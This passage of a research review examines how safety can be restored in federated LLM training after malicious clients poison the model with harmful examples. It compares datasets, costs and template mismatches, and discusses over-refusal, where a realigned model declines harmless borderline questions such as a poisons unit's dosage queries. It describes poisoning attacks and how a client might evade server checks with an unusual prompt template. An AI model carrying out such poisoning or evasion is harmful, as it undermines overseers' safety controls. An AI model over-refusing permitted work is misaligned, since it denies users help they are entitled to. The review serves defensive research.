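All three sources supplied the same number of examples, so the differences must come from what the examples contain. The existing dataset seems to have taught the model the wording of refusals better than the substance. In the run with WildChat and BeaverTails, it raised the Rule score to 57.31, but MD-Judge rated only 17.50% of answers as safe, so at least 39% contained a refusal phrase and still counted as unsafe. The damaged model's own examples gave a slightly lower Rule score, 51.54, but a much higher MD-Judge score, 57.69.

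Public safety data may contain few outright refusals. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Art of (Mis)alignment* that such datasets usually contain pairs of answers in which the preferred one is only more benign than the other. A model trained on them might learn to sound cautious while still providing most of what the user asked for. The generation procedure instead includes an explicit request for a safe response to every harmful question. Ye and colleagues don't identify their existing dataset, so this explanation is hard to check.

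Zhang and colleagues also found large differences between public datasets, in experiments on single models rather than federations. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to give harmful answers, then realigned it. Using 500 examples from the hh-rlhf dataset lowered the share of unsafe answers only from 74% to 63%. The safe-rlhf dataset worked much better, which they attribute to its larger sample (950 examples) and wider coverage (19 categories of harm instead of 10). Differences in coverage might also explain Ye and colleagues' results, though differences in size can't.

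The generated examples may also have had an advantage on the test, because the generation prompt specifies requests much like those in AdvBench. A model trained on longer conversations or subtler requests might learn broader caution and still score worse on AdvBench.

In some runs, Ye and colleagues used the same generated harmful questions for the refusal examples as for MaliciousGen, so the server could have been correcting the same answers the attackers had taught. This overlap doesn't seem to have mattered much, because realignment with another model's examples worked at least as well against BeaverTails, which has different questions.

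Examples written by another model probably worked better than the damaged model's own because they contained better refusals. Their lead on MD-Judge was 5 points without attackers and 10 to 24 points after an attack, so the attack may have made the damaged model's examples worse.

### Damage that outlasts the attackers

If the damage faded after the attackers left, the server might not need to realign the model. Li and colleagues tested this in a 14-round experiment with three safety-trained chat models, LoRA adapters and medical questions:

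| Phase | Clients taking part | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds 0–5 | Nine honest, three malicious | Rose to as much as 57% on AdvBench and 65% on JailbreakBench |
| Middle rounds | Nine honest | Changed little |
| Last four rounds | Three alignment clients | Fell below 10% on both |

The toy formula p = R / (R + H) fits the lack of change in the middle rounds, because the medical questions included neither refusal examples nor harmful ones. A detector like the one Tao and colleagues use to filter updates before aggregation can therefore prevent further damage, but it can't undo what the model has already learned.

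The alignment clients trained on conversations from CAI-Conversation-Harmless, a dataset that an AI system generated to teach models to be harmless. Li and colleagues describe realignment as extra training on a central server, but in this experiment the clients did it. The difference is probably small, since only these three clients took part in those rounds, and averaging updates from clients with similar data should work much like training on the server. But in a real federation, the server would have to trust these clients to use the right data.

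Li and colleagues report only that attack success ended below 10%. It had been below 4% before training, so it may not have returned to its original level.

### Why two studies disagree about cost

Li and colleagues found that realignment could reduce accuracy. During the last four rounds, LLaMA-3.2-3B-Instruct lost up to 3 points on medical questions, the task it was training for, and 20 points on mathematics problems. They conclude that realignment may be unsuitable when performance on a particular task is critical. Ye and colleagues, by contrast, recommend it as a final step before releasing any model trained with federated instruction tuning.

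The two studies measured different things. MT-1 is a broad score for the quality of answers, and Llama2-7B scored only about 4 out of 10, so it had few advanced skills to lose. Li and colleagues counted correct answers to exam questions and mathematics problems, in chat models that could already do well on them. MT-1 covers many subjects besides mathematics, so a model could lose much of its mathematical ability without a large change in its score.

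The training data and learning rates also differed. Ye and colleagues mixed neutral examples with refusals to protect helpfulness, whereas Li and colleagues' alignment clients used only safety conversations, with no medical questions or mathematics to maintain those skills. Li and colleagues' learning rate was 0.001, twenty times Ye and colleagues' initial rate. Both studies used the AdamW optimizer, which moves each parameter by roughly the learning rate at every step, so Li and colleagues' four rounds of 50 steps could move a parameter by up to about 0.2. Ye and colleagues' 500 steps could move it by only 0.025 if they kept their initial rate for realignment.

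Some of the lost accuracy might reflect formatting errors rather than lost knowledge. Li and colleagues extracted each answer from the model's response, so a correct answer in an unexpected format could have counted as wrong. After Zhang and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on harmful examples with LoRA, almost 22% of its responses on one reading test no longer followed the required format. When they used LoRA to realign another damaged copy of the model, its average score on four general tests fell from 77.52 to 55.78, which they again attribute to poorer instruction-following. Formatting errors would still be a problem for a hospital whose software depends on a fixed format, but they might be easier to correct than lost medical knowledge.

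The 3-point loss may matter more to the clients than the 20-point one. In Li and colleagues' other experiments, 20 rounds of federated training raised Phi-3.5-Mini-Instruct's accuracy on medical questions by less than 8 points. If realignment lowered that accuracy by 3 points, it would cancel more than a third of the gain.

Other studies of single models also disagree about whether restoring safety must make a model less useful. *HyperSafe* (2026) describes a basic trade-off between safety and usefulness in methods that change a model's weights after fine-tuning. It instead leaves the model unchanged and attaches a small network that decides whether to answer or refuse. *LSSF* (2026) reports restoring safety without harming performance on downstream tasks. It corrects the model only along a few directions associated with safety, which it finds to be separate from those for general ability.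 That separation is hard to reconcile with Ponkshe and colleagues' finding that safety training and ordinary training change models along overlapping directions.

The choice of training method can also affect how much usefulness the model loses. Zhang and colleagues compared six methods and found that direct preference optimization, which trains on preferred and rejected answers, generally restored safety best but reduced usefulness most. It lost its safety advantage on models that attackers had damaged using LoRA. This exception matters because malicious clients in federated instruction tuning normally train LoRA adapters.

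### Dependence on the prompt template

Software wraps each request to a chat model in a prompt template, fixed text that marks the user's turn and may include general instructions. Guo, Ma and colleagues (2026) found in *On-Policy Distillation for LLM Safety* that a realigned model may refuse harmful requests in one template and answer them in another. Their tests used a single chat model rather than federated training. An attacker fine-tuned the model on a useful task and 1,500 harmful examples, and a defender then tried to repair it without knowing which template the attacker had used.

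The study tested four existing repair methods. SSRD corrects the model's internal representations, RESTA adds a precomputed safety correction to its weights, and rollback moves some of the weights back toward their original values. Soft-SFT is the closest to Ye and colleagues' remedy. It uses supervised training designed to make refusals last beyond the first few words. Guo and colleagues' own method is ROPD.

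The table gives attack success rates for Llama-2-7B-Chat, which the attacker had trained to write database queries. The attacker used the model's normal chat template, and the success rate before repair was 62.1%.

| Method | Repaired and tested in chat template (%) | Repaired in chat template, tested in minimal one (%) | Repaired and tested in minimal template (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSRD | 3.1 | 22.3 | 46.3 |
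| RESTA | 6.3 | 24.1 | 53.1 |
| Soft-SFT | 6.3 | 36.4 | 49.9 |
| Rollback | 30.9 | 42.3 | 28.9 |
| ROPD | 2.4 | 19.7 | 28.3 |

Four of the five methods looked successful when the defender both repaired and tested the model in the chat template. When a user switched to a minimal template, all of them became less safe. Guo and colleagues conclude that the repairs depend on the prompt and aren't a lasting change to the model.

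That conclusion is too strong for some of the methods. Before the attack, the model already answered 18.6% of the harmful requests in the minimal template, compared with 1.7% in the chat template. ROPD's 19.7% is therefore close to full recovery, and SSRD and RESTA were only a few points worse. Soft-SFT and rollback repaired much less of the damage.

A mismatch was more harmful when the defender chose the wrong template for the repair itself. When ROPD repaired the model in the minimal template, the model still answered 26.0% of harmful requests in the attacker's chat template, even with 6,500 repair examples, the most ROPD used. With a matching template, the figure was 1.8%. More data reduced the harm from a mismatch only slowly, since the model answered 41.6% of harmful requests after repair with 512 examples.

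This could be a serious problem in a federation, because the server can't see which template a malicious client uses. The client could write its harmful examples in an unusual template, and the server might then realign and test the model only in the standard one. The risk would be greater if the federation published the model's weights, since users could then choose any template. If the server hosted the model instead, it could control the template. Neither Ye and colleagues nor Li and colleagues tested a mismatch between the client's template and the server's.

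### Distillation from two teachers

ROPD reduces this dependence by training a copy of the damaged model, called the student, to imitate two frozen teacher models. On harmful requests, the student imitates the original model from before the attack, which restores its refusals. On examples of the useful task, it imitates the damaged model, which has learned that task. Because the student starts out identical to this second teacher, the task examples mainly keep its new skill from changing.

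In ordinary refusal training, the model learns to reproduce one recorded answer. In ROPD, it learns to match the probabilities that the teacher gives to many possible next tokens. Let q(v) be the teacher's probability for token v and p(v) the student's. The loss at each position is

ℓ = Σ q(v) log[q(v)/p(v)] + q̄ log(q̄/p̄)

where the sum covers the teacher's K most likely tokens, and q̄ and p̄ are the total probabilities that the teacher and student give to all other tokens. The loss is zero when the probabilities match.

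Suppose K = 1 and the teacher gives a probability of 0.9 to a word that begins a refusal, while the student gives it only 0.2. The loss is

0.9 log(0.9/0.2) + 0.1 log(0.1/0.8) ≈ 1.15

Training then raises the student's probability for that word toward 0.9. Guo and colleagues argue that the original model's tendency to refuse depends less on the template than written refusals do, so the student should learn to refuse in a way that generalizes better.

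With 1,500 examples, ROPD reduced attack success on Llama-2-7B-Chat from 62.1% to 2.4% in the chat template. The model wrote 62.6% of database queries correctly, compared with 61.1% before the repair. Soft-SFT reduced attack success to 6.3%, but the share of correct queries fell to 35.8%. When Guo and colleagues removed the task teacher in a separate test, attack success barely changed, but correct queries fell from 60.7% to 56.3%. The neutral examples in Ye and colleagues' remedy have a similar purpose to the task teacher.

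A server could try ROPD on the combined model, but it would need an original model with safety training and a set of task examples, and it may not have either. A federation has the first if it starts from a chat model, but not if it starts from a plain pre-trained model, as in Ye and colleagues' main experiments. Of the 1,500 examples in Guo and colleagues' run, 1,250 came from the task, and in a federation the clients keep such data private. Public or generated examples might be good enough, but this is untested.

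### Narrow tests and excessive refusal

Ye and colleagues measured safety only on AdvBench. The three safety benchmarks they describe are three ways of scoring answers to the same requests. The high scores could partly reflect the similarity between those requests and the generated training questions. Li and colleagues trained on a separate dataset, and attack success fell on both AdvBench and JailbreakBench, which provides some reassurance. Neither study shows whether a realigned model resists elaborate jailbreak prompts or harmful requests in other languages.

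The two studies also don't measure whether realignment makes the model refuse harmless requests that only sound dangerous, and the scores they report would hardly reveal it. The neutral examples should reduce this risk, but Ye and colleagues' procedure generates everyday questions, which are unlikely to include many borderline requests.

*Poison Once, Refuse Forever* limited safety examples to 3% of each client's data to avoid excessive refusal. Zhu and colleagues, whose method replaces harmful answers with refusals on clients' devices, checked for it with the XSTest benchmark. A server could run the same test after realignment.

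Excessive refusal could hurt some clients more than others. Generic refusal examples could teach the model to decline a poisons unit's questions about lethal doses, and the server's operators might not notice because they have never seen the unit's data.

### When training continues after the repair

Ye and colleagues realign the model once, after the last round. A federation that keeps training would have to repeat this, since Li and colleagues' attackers did most of their damage within five rounds. Realignment also protects only the final version the server releases. Clients receive the damaged model throughout training, so an honest client that starts using its copy early would have no protection.

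Experiments by Ma and colleagues show how much safety can change as training continues. They tested detectors, not realignment, in a federation that trained on one subject after another with attackers present. With Safe-FedLLM's step detector, the MD-Judge score on requests from the first subject was 96.04 after training on the second subject, 43.12 after the third and 94.17 after the fourth. The recovery probably came from the honest clients' refusal examples, which the honest clients in Li and colleagues' experiment didn't have. Supplying refusal examples regularly during training might therefore prevent some of the damage that a single repair at the end has to correct. Li and colleagues suggest building safety training into the federated process but didn't test it.

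Repeated realignment may become less effective. Zhang and colleagues put a single model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, through five cycles of harmful training and realignment using ORPO, a method that combines ordinary instruction tuning with a comparison between preferred and rejected answers. Each realignment left the model somewhat less safe than the previous one had, and its general performance declined modestly. Harmful training also lost some of its effect. Each cycle repeated the full training set, whereas a federation could realign the model before much damage had built up.

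### What the server needs

Realignment requires the server, rather than the clients, to have good safety data. The weak results with the existing dataset suggest that public data may not be enough. Generating examples with another model worked much better, but the result then depends on which requests that model refuses. The server can avoid outside help by generating examples with the damaged model itself, but safety is then weaker and helpfulness is sometimes lower.

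The server also needs a way to check whether realignment is necessary. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, Gemma-2-9B-it resisted most attempts to make it unsafe. Using LoRA, its memory-saving variant QLoRA, or ORPO to realign the model after those failed attacks made it less safe. The server could test the model before and after realignment and keep the earlier version if safety got worse.
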